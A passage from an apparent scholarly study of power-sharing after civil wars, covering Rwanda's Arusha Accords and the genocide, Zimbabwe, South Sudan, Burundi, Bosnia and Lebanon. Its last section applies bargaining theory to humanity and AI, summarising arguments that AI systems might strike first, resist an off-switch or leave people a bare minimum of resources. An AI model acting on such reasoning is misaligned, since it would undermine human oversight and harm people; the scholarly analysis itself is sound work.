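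In each case the winners did not need force, because the rules were already giving them what they wanted. Elections transferred political offices in a day but did not change who commanded the army. These three cases were chosen because the declining party seized power, so they cannot show how often declining parties do this. South Africa's National Party handed over the presidency in 1994 even though it had a far stronger army.

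### Rwanda before the accords

Rwanda's population resembles Burundi's, but in Rwanda Hutu leaders took control around independence. Alan Kuperman estimates in *Explaining the Ultimate Escalation in Rwanda* (2003) that violence between 1959 and 1967 killed about 20,000 Tutsi and drove another 200,000 abroad. Juvénal Habyarimana, an officer from the north-west, seized the presidency in 1973 and ruled through a single party, the MRND.

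In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a movement led by Tutsi refugees in Uganda, invaded Rwanda. Habyarimana also faced rivals at home. He legalised opposition parties in 1991, and in April 1992 gave them nine ministries while his own party kept ten. Most opposition leaders were Hutu, and for a time they found the RPF's military pressure useful.

Peace talks in Arusha, Tanzania, settled the division of ministries and assembly seats in January 1993. In February the RPF broke a seven-month ceasefire, doubled its territory within two weeks and came within about twenty miles of the capital, Kigali. The RPF said it had attacked to stop massacres of Tutsi. Human Rights Watch notes that the massacres had ended more than a week earlier, and thinks the RPF wanted to force progress in the talks. The advance helped drive about a million people from their homes. The RPF pulled back after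 France sent more troops to support the government. But the RPF had shown that it could probably defeat the Rwandan army.

The negotiators settled the army terms after this offensive. Habyarimana had first offered the RPF 15 percent of the combined army, but it got 40 percent of the troops and half the command posts.

### What the accords divided

The *Protocol of Agreement on Power-Sharing* and the *Protocol of Agreement on the Integration of the Armed Forces*, both part of the Arusha Accords, set out the shares.

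| | Ministerial posts | Assembly seats | Troops | Command posts, headquarters to battalion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRND and the government army | 5 | 11 | 60% | 50% |
| RPF | 5 | 11 | 40% | 50% |
| MDR (opposition) | 4, including prime minister | 11 | – | – |
| PSD (opposition) | 3 | 11 | – | – |
| Liberal Party (opposition) | 3 | 11 | – | – |
| PDC (opposition) | 1 | 4 | – | – |
| Other registered parties | 0 | 1 each | – | – |
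| Total | 21 | 70 | 13,000 soldiers | – |

Habyarimana would stay president until elections, but without a veto over laws or cabinet decisions. The cabinet would decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. With all 21 members present, 14 could carry a decision and eight could block one. The RPF and the opposition had 16 between them, so the MRND needed three allies to block anything. Decisions on defence and security, however, required full consensus, and the MRND kept the defence ministry.

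These shares followed military strength much more closely than population. Tutsi were perhaps a tenth of the population, and the RPF would probably have done badly in an election. Its leaders therefore had their own reason to insist on half the command posts, which would still protect them after voters chose a mainly Hutu government.

### Who stood to lose

Habyarimana had the most to fear from the power-sharing protocol, which gave the Supreme Court criminal jurisdiction over the president and offered him no amnesty for the massacres his government had organised. His circle of north-western officers and businessmen would lose control of contracts and appointments.

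Many soldiers would lose their jobs. A new army of 13,000 and a gendarmerie of 6,000 would replace about 20,000 RPF fighters and more than 30,000 government soldiers and police. If the 60:40 split applied to both services, each side would keep about 38 percent of its men. Senior officers would have to retire at 50, which threatened many officers of Habyarimana's generation.

Local officials were to be reviewed within three months of the new government taking office, and anyone involved in the violence would be dismissed. A similar review in February 1993 had removed about a quarter of the burgomasters, who ran the communes. The Coalition for the Defence of the Republic (CDR), a party more openly anti-Tutsi than the MRND, had no ministry. It could claim one assembly seat if it first renounced violence and ethnic discrimination.

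Habyarimana signed on 4 August 1993 because he had run out of money. The war was consuming about 70 percent of the state's operating budget, and donors, including France and the World Bank, had told him they would stop payments unless he signed by 9 August. His signature is therefore weak evidence that he or his supporters accepted the terms, and he had called an earlier part of the agreement a "scrap of paper".

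### How the hardliners organised

Preparations began well before the final signature. In October 1992 the defence ministry received 20,000 rifles and 20,000 hand grenades, although the army had only about 30,000 men and was not expanding. Human Rights Watch traced some of the surplus to local police and civilians. Army headquarters had also ordered its units to list supposed "accomplices" of the RPF. From 1992 the MRND's youth militia, the Interahamwe, attacked Tutsi and opposition supporters, and soldiers trained its recruits at remote camps.

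Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, the senior official at the defence ministry, wanted a wider force. In his 1993 appointment book he sketched a "self-defence" programme of about sixty men in each commune. He planned to give firearms to a third of the recruits, while the rest would use spears, bows and machetes. He had about 500 guns handed out in the north-west before the defence minister, James Gasana, ordered them back. Gasana fled abroad that July, saying his life was in danger.

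Import licences issued between January 1993 and March 1994 covered 581,000 kilograms of machetes, about double the usual quantity and enough to arm one Hutu man in three. In August 1993 a new radio station, RTLM, built an audience with popular music, and it later broadcast propaganda and directions to the killers.

The RPF's February offensive had made many opposition leaders doubt that it wanted to share power. In July 1993 the MDR, the leading opposition party, split, partly over how far to trust the RPF, and the wing that distrusted it was much larger. Some Hutu politicians still defended the Arusha Accords, but the news from Burundi discredited their position. Ndadaye had won a fair election and made concessions to the minority, and Tutsi soldiers had killed him anyway. The accords were about to give the RPF, which was also Tutsi-led, half the command posts in Rwanda's army. Some 300,000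 Burundian refugees brought accounts of their army's reprisals to Rwanda, and RTLM falsely reported that Ndadaye's killers had tortured and mutilated him.

Two days after the murder, Froduald Karamira, a leader of the MDR, told a rally in Kigali that the RPF's commander, Paul Kagame, was among the plotters, and urged Hutu to look for "the enemy among us". The movement took the name Hutu Power. The larger wing of the MDR joined it, and the Liberal Party formally split several weeks later. In each party, both wings claimed the right to fill the party's seats.

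This changed how cabinet votes could divide. If the Power wings had named every MDR and Liberal minister except the prime minister, they and the MRND would have had 11 of the 21 votes, enough to block any decision but not to pass one. The quarrel over nominations helped keep the transitional government from taking office, which the accords had called for within 37 days.

### What the UN force could do

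The accords called for a neutral force to guarantee security throughout Rwanda, track down hidden weapons and disarm civilians. One UN military expert recommended at least 8,000 soldiers, and the force's commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, asked for 4,500. The United States, which paid almost a third of peacekeeping costs and had just suffered a damaging failure in Somalia, first proposed 500. In October 1993 the Security Council approved 2,548.

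The Council also reduced the force's duties. The force was to "contribute to" security only in Kigali, and diplomats removed the tasks of finding and collecting weapons. In January 1994 an informer told Dallaire about arms caches and a plan to kill Tutsi, but UN headquarters refused to let Dallaire raid the caches. His troops could patrol, escort politicians, investigate incidents and report. They were short of ammunition, armoured vehicles, food and medicine, and the UN did not approve their budget until 4 April.

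Dallaire's rules of engagement included a paragraph under which his troops would act to prevent crimes against humanity, and headquarters never amended it. The force therefore had some authority to protect civilians but lacked the equipment, reserves and political support to do so on a large scale.

On 6 April 1994 missiles brought down Habyarimana's plane as it approached Kigali. Who fired them is still disputed. Within hours Hutu extremists had taken effective control and begun killing. Soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, the next morning. Boniface Ngulinzira, who had signed the first power-sharing protocol for the government, died within days. Soldiers, militias, officials and many ordinary citizens then hunted down Tutsi across the country. Kuperman estimates that they killed about 500,000 Tutsi, nearly 80 percent of those in Rwanda. Andy Storey's *Structural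 Violence and the Struggle for State Power in Rwanda* puts the total dead at 800,000 to 850,000, including Hutu opponents. The killing ended in most places only when the RPF won the war in July.

### Did the terms provoke the extremists?

Christopher Clapham (1998), in *Rwanda*, blames the standard method of mediation for the failure to avert genocide. Mediators give all the warring parties roughly equal standing, arrange a ceasefire and seek terms that everyone can accept, to be followed by supervised elections. They did this conscientiously in Rwanda, but the method assumes that the parties prefer a share of power to war, which was not true of some powerful Rwandans.

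Kuperman puts more weight on the RPF's choices. RPF officials told him they had expected perhaps five to ten thousand reprisal killings when they invaded, and by late 1993 they expected tens of thousands. He argues that the RPF might have averted genocide by accepting less control of the army, or by letting the Hutu Power wings choose their parties' ministers. He adds that this explanation does not excuse the genocide.

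The people who planned, ordered and carried out the killings are responsible for them. The RPF's decisions can help explain why Hutu leaders feared losing power, and the RPF is responsible for the civilians its own troops killed. But the accords did not oblige anyone to murder unarmed people, and many Hutu who also stood to lose from the accords refused to take part.

Kuperman's list of earlier massacres weakens part of his case. Five major outbreaks of violence against Tutsi between 1990 and early 1993 followed challenges to Habyarimana's control: two RPF attacks, a demand for power-sharing, and the signings of two protocols. If the regime's supporters killed Tutsi whenever it had to give up some power, a smaller RPF share of the army might not have satisfied them.

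The rifles, the lists and Bagosora's plan all came before the army terms, so those terms cannot have started the preparations. They may still have helped the hardliners recruit officers who faced retirement. But the preparations began only after the war did. Kuperman notes that Tutsi in Rwanda suffered no organised violence in the seventeen years before the invasion, which is strong evidence that the war was a necessary condition.

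It is harder to establish when the hardliners decided on genocide. The UN's tribunal for Rwanda convicted Bagosora of genocide in 2008 but acquitted him of conspiring to commit it before April 1994. The judges found that the weapons, lists and militias were consistent with a plan for genocide but could also have served a struggle for power. Helen Hintjens, in *Explaining the 1994 genocide in Rwanda*, treats the genocide as a last-ditch attempt by an unpopular government to stay in power. The early murders of politicians who supported the accords fit her reading, because those politicians would have been needed to form the transitional government.

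Fear of losing office does not fully explain why Rwanda's hardliners chose to exterminate a people, since Fiji's soldiers had a similar motive and took over almost without bloodshed. An explanation also has to include the racial ideology the hardliners had promoted for years, their control of local government and the fear that the war created.

The case for blaming weak enforcement depends on whether an early use of force, which nobody tried, would have worked. Scott Feil (1998), in *Preventing Genocide*, argues that it might have. Kuperman estimates that the killers murdered 200,000 people in the first two weeks, so a force assembled after the killing began would have come too late for many victims, while soldiers already in Kigali with enough equipment could have acted at once. Burundi lends the case slight support, because the officers who killed Ndadaye gave up formal power under diplomatic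 pressure alone. The comparison is limited, though, because those officers kept control of the army, while Rwanda's hardliners expected to lose control of theirs.

The war and the ideology together seem to explain the genocide better than the exact terms of the accords do. The accords mattered more for the timing, because they set a date by which men who were already arming would lose their positions. The UN then left them free to keep arming.

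### What might have reduced the motive

Bruce Jones (1999), in *Civil War, the Peace Process and Genocide in Rwanda*, concludes that peacemakers can either give such opponents a stake in the new order or exclude them and make sure they cannot wreck it. The Arusha process excluded the extremists but left them armed.

The two remedies work better together. Suppose a faction would get nothing from a settlement and has a 0.3 chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the stake. Fighting is worth 0.24 of the stake to the faction, so its leaders will want at least that much not to fight. If a capable outside force cuts their chance of winning to 0.05, fighting is worth only 0.04, and safe exile with a pension might be enough. No such offer would satisfy people who want to destroy another group for its own sake, but it might draw away some of the officers and officials they depend on.

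In August 1992 Habyarimana apparently used a Jesuit priest to ask the RPF for an amnesty in return for his resignation, but the talks failed. Fiji's coup leaders did get immunity. Rabuka, who became prime minister in 1992, later backed a fairer constitution and left office peacefully after losing the 1999 election. Immunity may have made that easier, but it also left the coups unpunished, and other Fijians staged another in 2000. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that when nobody in Burundi prosecuted Ndadaye's killers, Rwandans could see that political murderers faced few consequences.

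Guarantees for losers have worked better where the losers had stopped planning to fight. South Africa promised the National Party cabinet seats for up to five years and protected the jobs and pensions of white officials. Burundi's settlement after 2000 reserved half the army for Tutsi. Rwanda's MRND also had guarantees, including the presidency, the defence ministry and the post of army chief of staff. But its defence minister used his position to protect the militia's training, telling colleagues that the young men would be guarding national parks.

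Habyarimana also demanded a place in the transitional government for the CDR. Kuperman thinks that more concessions of this kind might have appeased the hardliners. Given how cabinet seats were divided, the RPF could have let the Power wings name their ministers and still blocked decisions with its remaining allies. But this would have put people who were calling for attacks on Tutsi in charge of ministries, and the cabinet might have been unable to decide anything.

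Slower change might have made the losses easier to bear. South Tyrol took about thirty years to redistribute public jobs, and Colombia's parties extended their equal cabinet beyond the original deadline. The Arusha timetable allowed about eight months to retrain and merge the two armies, and three months to review every prefect and burgomaster. But Rwanda's transition ran seven months late, and the hardliners used that time to import machetes and train militias. A longer timetable would have required someone to collect the weapons in the meantime, a task the Security Council had removed from the UN force's mandate.

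## Dominant partners and deadlock: settlements that last in form

Rwanda's joint government never took office. In other countries the government forms and the weaker partner gets its ministries, but the stronger partner still makes the important decisions. Elsewhere the groups keep real vetoes and use them so freely that the government can hardly act. These last two kinds of settlement can stay in the constitution for years.

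### How a stronger partner empties a unity government

Some ministries matter much more than others, but negotiators usually just count them. Suppose a cabinet has 20 posts, with defence, interior, finance and justice each carrying 15 percent of the government's power and the other 16 carrying 2.5 percent each. A party that takes those four and six of the others has half the posts and 75 percent of the power.

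The stronger partner can extend its lead without openly breaking the agreement. It can appoint police chiefs, judges and governors alone, especially if the agreement is vague about how they are chosen. It can give its partner's posts to a rival faction within that partner's party. If it also runs the election that ends the transition, it can make a temporary advantage permanent. A weaker partner with no share of the army or the treasury can do little except complain or walk out.

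### Zimbabwe, 2009–2013

Robert Mugabe had ruled Zimbabwe since independence in 1980. In March 2008 his party, ZANU-PF, lost its majority in parliament. Morgan Tsvangirai, who led the main faction of the Movement for Democratic Change (MDC), won more votes for president than Mugabe but, by the official count, not the majority he needed to avoid a run-off. Soldiers and party militias then attacked MDC supporters and killed scores of them. Tsvangirai withdrew from the run-off, and Mugabe claimed victory.

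Neither Mugabe nor Tsvangirai could govern well alone. Inflation had destroyed the currency, and although Tsvangirai had the voters' support, he had no means of removing Mugabe, who had the army. They agreed to share power in September 2008, but quarrels over the key ministries delayed the new government until the following February, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). Sithole (2008), in *High Cost of Inclusive Government*, reported that Tsvangirai had wanted a cabinet of only 15 but accepted Mugabe's demand for 31. Mugabe's party alone got 15 of the 31 posts.

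| | ZANU-PF | Tsvangirai's MDC | Smaller MDC faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly seats in 2008 (of 210) | 99 | 100 | 10 |
| Highest posts | President, two vice-presidents | Prime minister, one deputy | One deputy prime minister |
| Cabinet posts agreed (of 31) | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| Some of its ministries | Defence, state security, justice, mines, local government | Finance, health, energy | Education |
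| Assembly seats in 2013 (of 210) | 160 | 49 | 0 |

The two MDC factions together had one more minister than ZANU-PF, but this mattered little because Mugabe chaired the cabinet and it was supposed to decide by consensus. ZANU-PF and the MDC each supplied a minister for home affairs, which covers the police, but Mugabe's police commissioner stayed in charge of the force. Some commanders had said they would never salute Tsvangirai. They went on meeting in their own committee, while the new security council that included him seldom met.

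Mugabe began making appointments alone before the MDC took office. In late 2008 he reappointed the central bank governor and chose a new attorney general without Tsvangirai's consent. The parties had agreed to divide the provincial governorships, but Mugabe filled all ten from ZANU-PF. Police arrested Roy Bennett, the MDC's choice for deputy agriculture minister, on the day ministers took their oaths. A court acquitted him in 2010, but Mugabe still refused to swear him in. Tsvangirai's ministers boycotted the cabinet in October 2009 and returned three weeks later, after neighbouring governments intervened, though most of their complaints were unresolved.

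The MDC held the finance ministry but had less control of money than it had expected. Its finance minister, Tendai Biti, budgeted for $600 million from Zimbabwe's new diamond fields in 2012. ZANU-PF held the mines ministry, and less than a tenth of that sum reached the treasury.

The new constitution that voters approved in March 2013 was probably the MDC's main achievement in government, apart from a more stable economy. It came too late to change the police, the army or the state broadcaster before the next election. The Constitutional Court ordered a vote by 31 July and refused requests for more time. The opposition never got a usable electronic copy of the voters' roll. Mugabe won 61 percent to Tsvangirai's 34 percent, and ZANU-PF then governed alone.

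Fraud and obstruction may not explain the whole result. Officials turned away about 305,000 people at polling stations, but Mugabe's lead was about 940,000 votes. The MDC had also lost support while in office. A 2012 Freedom House survey found that 20 percent of Zimbabweans backed it, down from 38 percent two years earlier, although many respondents would not say how they planned to vote. Joint government had helped end the economic crisis that had forced Mugabe to negotiate, so by 2013 he no longer needed a partner.

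ZANU-PF controlled most of the real decisions throughout the agreement. Because the agreement was temporary and ended with an election, as planned, a dataset could still record an orderly transition. The army, which the agreement had left almost untouched, removed Mugabe in 2017.

### South Sudan since 2018

South Sudan's 2018 agreement gave President Kiir's side 20 of 35 ministries. Machar's party got nine, and he returned as first vice-president. The two sides were supposed to merge their fighters into one army before the new government took office. The government took office in February 2020 before they had done so, and the first joint units did not finish training until August 2022.

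In March 2023 Kiir dismissed the defence minister, Angelina Teny, Machar's wife, who held one of his party's posts. Kiir took the ministry for his party and offered Machar's party the interior ministry in exchange. Fighting between the two sides' forces worsened in early 2025, and the government put Machar under house arrest that March. Prosecutors later charged him with treason and murder over an attack on an army garrison. He denies the charges. Some of his colleagues in the capital chose a new leader and stayed in government. Kiir had benefited from a similar split in 2016, when he replaced Machar with another member of Machar's movement.

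The formal arrangement ended on 22 September 2026. Kiir signed amendments that removed all the vice-presidents appointed under the 2018 deal and let him stay in office during the election period, according to Xinhua's *South Sudan president dissolves transitional gov't ahead of December elections* (2026). The same day he dissolved the unity government and the legislature and named caretaker ministers.

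ABC News' *South Sudan president dissolves transitional government ahead of delayed elections* (2026) notes that the road map to elections had foreseen a dissolution. It also quotes Abraham Awolich, a South Sudanese policy analyst, who thinks that dissolving everything at once without a new political settlement violated the agreement. In practice, joint government had already stopped eighteen months earlier, when Kiir's government detained his main partner.

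Outside experts disagreed about whether South Sudan should hold its December election. Researchers at the Institute for Security Studies, writing in allAfrica's *South Sudan* (2026), thought a credible vote was no longer possible and wanted to preserve the peace deal instead. Jan Pospisil argued in allAfrica's *South Sudan's First Elections Won't Be Perfect* (2026) that another delay could be riskier than a flawed vote. Kiir then ended the unity government, and in November the electoral commission postponed the vote to 11 February 2027, leaving the country without a joint or elected government. RFI's *South Sudan Postpones First National Elections Until February* (2026) describes escalating, deadly clashes between Kiir's forces and Machar's followers.

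### Burundi's quotas

Burundi's rules have lasted much longer. Its August 2000 peace agreement and 2005 constitution set shares for the Hutu (about 85 percent of the population), the Tutsi (about 14 percent) and the small Twa minority. Vandeginste and Raffoul (2023) list these shares.

| Institution | Quota |
|---|---|
| Council of ministers | 60% Hutu, 40% Tutsi |
| National Assembly | 60% Hutu, 40% Tutsi, plus three Twa members |
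| Senate | 50% Hutu, 50% Tutsi, plus three Twa members |
| Army and other security forces | 50% Hutu, 50% Tutsi |
| State-owned companies | 60% Hutu, 40% Tutsi |
| Heads of communes | No more than 67% from one group |

Decisions in the National Assembly originally needed a two-thirds majority, so Tutsi deputies could block them by voting together. Tutsi parties wanted a separate Tutsi electorate to choose these deputies, because they feared that "unrepresentative Tutsis" would otherwise fill the reserved seats. Hutu parties and the mediators refused, since separate electorates would harden the ethnic division. Instead, all citizens vote for party lists, and no more than two of any three consecutive candidates on a list can come from the same group. If the result still misses the quota, the electoral commission adds members.

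The CNDD-FDD, a former Hutu rebel movement that had taken no part in the 2000 talks, won the 2005 election. Its leader, Pierre Nkurunziza, had said it was "hostile to quotas". In power it obeyed the quotas but worked around them so that they barely constrained it. It divided or banned the parties that most Tutsi supported, and recruited its own Tutsi candidates. After a court ruling in 2008 and a change to the electoral law in 2009, deputies who disobeyed the party lost their seats. By 2020, 39 of the party's 86 deputies were Tutsi, a larger share than the quota required, but they could not use the veto against their own leaders.

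Vandeginste and Raffoul add that the party's important orders come increasingly from an informal group of generals, all of them Hutu former rebels. The quotas do not cover the party's youth wing, part of which has become a militia, or fix which ministries each group gets. In 2018 a new constitution ended the two-thirds rule and most power-sharing between parties. It extended ethnic quotas to the courts, where Tutsi lawyers had been strong, and ended the quotas in the feared intelligence service. It also required the Senate to review within five years whether to keep the quotas, and the review began in July 2023.

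Burundi's ethnic and gender quotas still applied at the June 2025 election. The authorities barred the main opposition party, and the CNDD-FDD won 96.5 percent of the vote and all 100 elected seats, according to International IDEA's *Ruling party CNDD-FDD wins all seats in legislative elections* (2025). The commission then added 11 members to meet the quotas. Bloomberg's *Burundi ruling party wins all seats in National Assembly* (2025) gives the ruling party 108 of the final 111 seats and Twa members the other three. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that ruling-party officials and youths had intimidated and threatened people. allAfrica's *Burundi* (2026) reports that the main opposition leader, Agathon Rwasa, cannot stand in the May 2027 presidential election because the Constitutional Court rejected his appeal on 1 December 2026.

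Power-sharing between parties in Burundi has therefore broken down through a takeover, but the ethnic settlement has not clearly failed. The country has had no large-scale violence between Hutu and Tutsi since 2005. Hutu and Tutsi were on both sides in 2015, when Nkurunziza's bid for a third term set off protests, a failed coup and severe repression. Vandeginste and Raffoul partly credit the quotas and mixed lists, because every serious party had to recruit from both groups. They warn that ending the quotas could undo this.

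The Tutsi parties were nevertheless right about the reserved seats. Tutsi politicians have kept 40 percent of the seats in the assembly, but no independent party there defends Tutsi voters. The Hutu-led ruling party tolerates generous fixed shares because they no longer limit it much, so real power has shifted to the stronger side without any change in the official shares.

### Rule by veto in Bosnia

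Bosnia's Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs have kept effective vetoes. The 1995 Dayton Agreement ended a war that had killed about 100,000 people. It left a weak central state above two largely self-governing halves, Republika Srpska and the Bosniak–Croat Federation. The central parliament's upper house has five delegates for each group, and its lower house has 28 members from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska.

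Small minorities can stop decisions in Bosnia, as they can in Lebanon.

| What they can stop | Who can stop it | Share of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Any sitting of Bosnia's upper house | Three of one group's five delegates, by staying away | 20% |
| A bill in Bosnia's lower house | Ten of the 14 members from Republika Srpska | 24% |
| The election of a Lebanese president | 43 of 128 deputies, by staying away | 34% |
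| A major decision in Lebanon's 2008 cabinet | 11 of 30 ministers | 37% |

Three upper-house delegates from one group can also declare that a bill threatens their people's vital interest. The bill then needs a majority within each group, unless another group objects, in which case the constitutional court may have to decide. Politicians have used the lower-house block far more often, which does not require them to show that a vital interest is at stake.

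These vetoes also make their own reform harder. In 2006 the main parties negotiated amendments that would have narrowed the vetoes and replaced the three-member presidency with a president chosen by parliament. The package needed 28 votes in the lower house and got 26. Some opponents thought it weakened their group's protection, while others thought it left too much of the old system in place.

Bosnia's constitution still bars citizens who are not Bosniak, Croat or Serb from the presidency and the upper house. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2009. The rules also shut out many members of the three groups. A Serb living in the Federation cannot stand for the presidency, and neither can a Bosniak or Croat living in Republika Srpska. Later plaintiffs have won similar cases, but the political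 parties have not agreed on an amendment.

Bosnia kept functioning partly because an outsider could overrule its politicians. An international official called the High Representative oversees the Dayton Agreement. In 1997 the governments supervising the peace confirmed that the High Representative could impose laws and dismiss officials. Holders of the post imposed a national flag and common car number plates, which helped people travel safely between the country's two halves. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in one day.

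These powers ended individual deadlocks but may have encouraged more of them. A party leader who expects the High Representative to impose an unpopular law can vote against it, please his supporters and still get its benefits. Voters cannot remove the High Representative, so the arrangement does little to make Bosnian leaders answerable for the results.

In 2023 Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, signed laws rejecting decisions by the High Representative and the constitutional court. A Bosnian court convicted him for this in 2025 and barred him from office for six years. His allies in parliament passed laws to keep state police and prosecutors out of Republika Srpska. After several tense months, he left office and parliament repealed the laws, without a war. One reason may be that Bosnia had merged its separate armies by 2006, under heavy foreign pressure, so Dodik had police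 but no army to use in the dispute.

### Lebanon since 2005

Lebanon's parliament needs two-thirds of its members present to begin electing a president, so any bloc with more than a third can prevent a vote. After Syrian troops left in 2005, rival coalitions repeatedly blocked votes this way. The presidency was vacant from November 2007 to May 2008, from May 2014 to October 2016, and from October 2022 to January 2025, about five years in all.

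The first of these vacancies ended with the Doha Agreement of May 2008, which Qatar mediated after Hezbollah's fighters had seized much of west Beirut. The rival parties agreed to make the army commander, Michel Suleiman, president and to use smaller electoral districts. They also divided the 30 cabinet posts, giving 16 to the parliamentary majority, 11 to the opposition led by Hezbollah and its allies, and three to the president. Under the Taif rules, important cabinet decisions need a two-thirds majority, so 11 ministers could block them. They could also bring down the government by resigning, because it falls if more than a third of its ministers resign. Eleven ministers brought down the next government this way in January 2011.

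Doha fits the view that shares of power must follow strength. Hezbollah had shown that it could defeat its rivals in the capital, and within two weeks it had the cabinet veto it had been demanding for eighteen months. The parties kept the equal division of parliament between Christians and Muslims but added this protection for the side that had become stronger, and so avoided a longer war.

Elections have also come late. The parliament elected in 2009 for four years extended its own term three times and sat until 2018. In March 2026 Hezbollah attacked Israel after the killing of Iran's supreme leader, and Lebanon was again at war. On 9 March deputies voted 76 to 41, with four abstentions, to postpone that May's election by two years, according to The New Arab's *Lebanon postpones parliamentary elections by two years* (2026). International IDEA's *Parliamentary elections postponed by two years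 until 2028* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld the delay in April but said that parliament should shorten it if conditions allowed.

The war was a serious reason for delay, since fighting had driven many voters from their homes, but politicians had other reasons too. The New Arab cites a diplomatic source who said that Hezbollah's opponents had sought a postponement, with American encouragement, before the fighting began. Hezbollah and its ally Amal were meanwhile trying to stop Lebanese citizens abroad from voting in the countries where they live. A similar dispute over emigrants delayed the 1943 election.

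### Is deadlock better than war?

Defenders of deadlocked settlements can point out that neither Bosnia nor Lebanon has returned to the kind of civil war that its settlement ended. Lebanon's war killed perhaps 150,000 people, and a parliament that cannot pass a budget does far less harm than a militia with artillery. On this view, outsiders who press for a more efficient constitution risk reopening questions that people were recently killing each other over.

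Critics reply that deadlock also does harm, which accumulates. Lebanon's parliament passed no budget from 2006 to 2016. The country's leaders borrowed heavily and avoided reforms that would have hurt any community's politicians. In 2019 the banking system collapsed, and the currency later lost more than 95 percent of its value. In August 2020 ammonium nitrate that officials had left in Beirut's port for six years exploded and killed more than 200 people. The vetoes do not explain all of this, since corruption and negligence also exist in countries without power-sharing, but they let each leader easily obstruct a remedy and made it hard for voters to punish anyone.

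Leaders may also prefer deadlock even when it is more dangerous in the long run. Suppose that reopening a settlement carries a 10 percent risk of war but removes the danger if it succeeds, while leaving it alone carries a 2 percent risk every year. Over a four-year term, the risk from waiting is about 8 percent, so a politician who thinks only about the next election will wait. Over twenty years, it reaches 33 percent. If the yearly risk halved every five years as people grew used to peace, the total would still be about 17 percent. Nobody can measure these risks accurately, and a failed reform might do more damage than assumed here. Still, each government could make a sensible choice for its own term and leave its successors worse off.

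Whether a takeover or a deadlock turns violent seems to depend more on who has an army than on the constitution. Burundi and Bosnia had merged their rival forces, and Zimbabwe's MDC never had any. In those three countries, one side could take over, or block the government for years, without starting a civil war. South Sudan's rivals kept separate forces, and the takeover there led to renewed fighting. In Lebanon, a cabinet dispute became street battles in 2008 because Hezbollah was armed. Five countries are too few to prove the point, but they fit the pattern in Yemen.

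But merging the armies can remove the threat that deters a takeover, a risk the south might have faced in Yemen. In Burundi, the CNDD-FDD evaded the quotas without much risk of a Tutsi revolt. Bosnian Serbs and Croats kept their vetoes after giving up separate armies, but they had their own territory and foreign governments overseeing the agreement.

Lebanon faces the opposite problem. Its government has committed to disarming Hezbollah, which suffered major losses against Israel. Disarmament would remove the danger of Hezbollah using force as it did in 2008, but it would also weaken the group suddenly. In Fearon and Powell's model, such a loss of strength gives a declining party reason to fight early. A new election could have shown how much support each side still had. Instead, the parties must negotiate with the seats they won in 2022, before most of Hezbollah's losses, possibly until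 2028.

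## Whether the comparison extends to humanity and superintelligent AI

Several scholars apply Fearon's bargaining model to people and AI. If AI systems keep gaining capability, humanity is the declining party. In any agreement guaranteeing them a share of resources or decisions, people would then face the commitment problem that the YSP faced in Yemen.

### Growing capability as a commitment problem

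In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with people's. He expects goals to conflict because developers cannot yet reliably give AI the goals they intend, and because more resources and autonomy help with almost any goal.

People might attack AI systems early because they would expect the systems to demand more once they were stronger. The systems might anticipate this and attack first. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in strength: more computing power and data make AI systems steadily more capable, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI may increasingly help to design its own successors. The last two could produce sudden jumps. In the earlier model, war could break out if one side's chance of winning rose by more than 25 percentage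 points between rounds. In Lebanon, births would have taken generations to shift the odds that far.

Some compromises would themselves change who is stronger. AI systems would lose power by accepting an off-switch, and people would lose power by letting AI systems improve themselves, even within limits. Such terms are hard to settle because whoever concedes is weaker in later disputes, which is also why states resist ceding a mountain pass.

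Goldstein compares people and AI to two ethnic groups in one country. He thinks existing states may well keep AI systems in something like slavery, which would give the systems a motive for civil war. But human enemies often limit their wars because each has civilians and cities that the other could attack. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

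His most direct remedy is to cap the growth of AI capability and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. If the cap held, strength would never shift fast enough to make an early attack worthwhile. He also suggests giving AIs a political role, either as citizens of existing democracies or in a separate democratic AI state, perhaps in Antarctica. This proposal relies on research finding that democracies almost never fight each other. The record of power-sharing is less encouraging, since elections in Pakistan and Burundi prompted armies to attack the winners.

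Goldstein limits his argument to a wide middle range of capability. If one side is vastly stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting, and he thinks bargaining models then no longer apply, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills. For example, if an AI were 99 percent certain to win a war that would destroy 1 percent of the stake, it would insist on about 98 percent and leave people 2 percent at most. Superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people at virtually everything, could fall outside the range he covers.

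### What an AI that no longer needs people would leave them

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), Aydin Mohseni asks whether a peaceful agreement between humanity and superintelligent AI would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. This is a different question from whether there would be a war.

In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. A share *x* is worth 1 − e^(−*sx*) to people, where *s* is how productively people use resources. Before AI, people have the whole unit and *s* is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 10, a tenth of the resources gives them the same payoff.

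Suppose that people need a tenth of the resources and the AI uses whatever they do not receive for its own goal. Part of its output depends on human labour, institutions and infrastructure, but it attaches no value to people's welfare and loses nothing else if bargaining fails. If 30 percent of its output depends on people, it could produce 70 percent without them, so it gains from any agreement that leaves them less than 30 percent of the resources, including one that gives them the tenth they need. If only 5 percent of its output depends on people, it will leave them at most 5 percent of the resources. The cutoff is a tenth of the AI's output, provided that people can keep working on a tenth of the resources. The AI's overall capability does not change this cutoff, because it raises output with and without human help in the same proportion.

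Staying above the cutoff makes a good agreement possible but does not guarantee one. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people only enough to keep them working. If 5 percent of the resources were enough for that, and conflict would leave people worse off, they would accept a payoff of 0.39 rather than fight, even though they would lose more than a third of what they had before.

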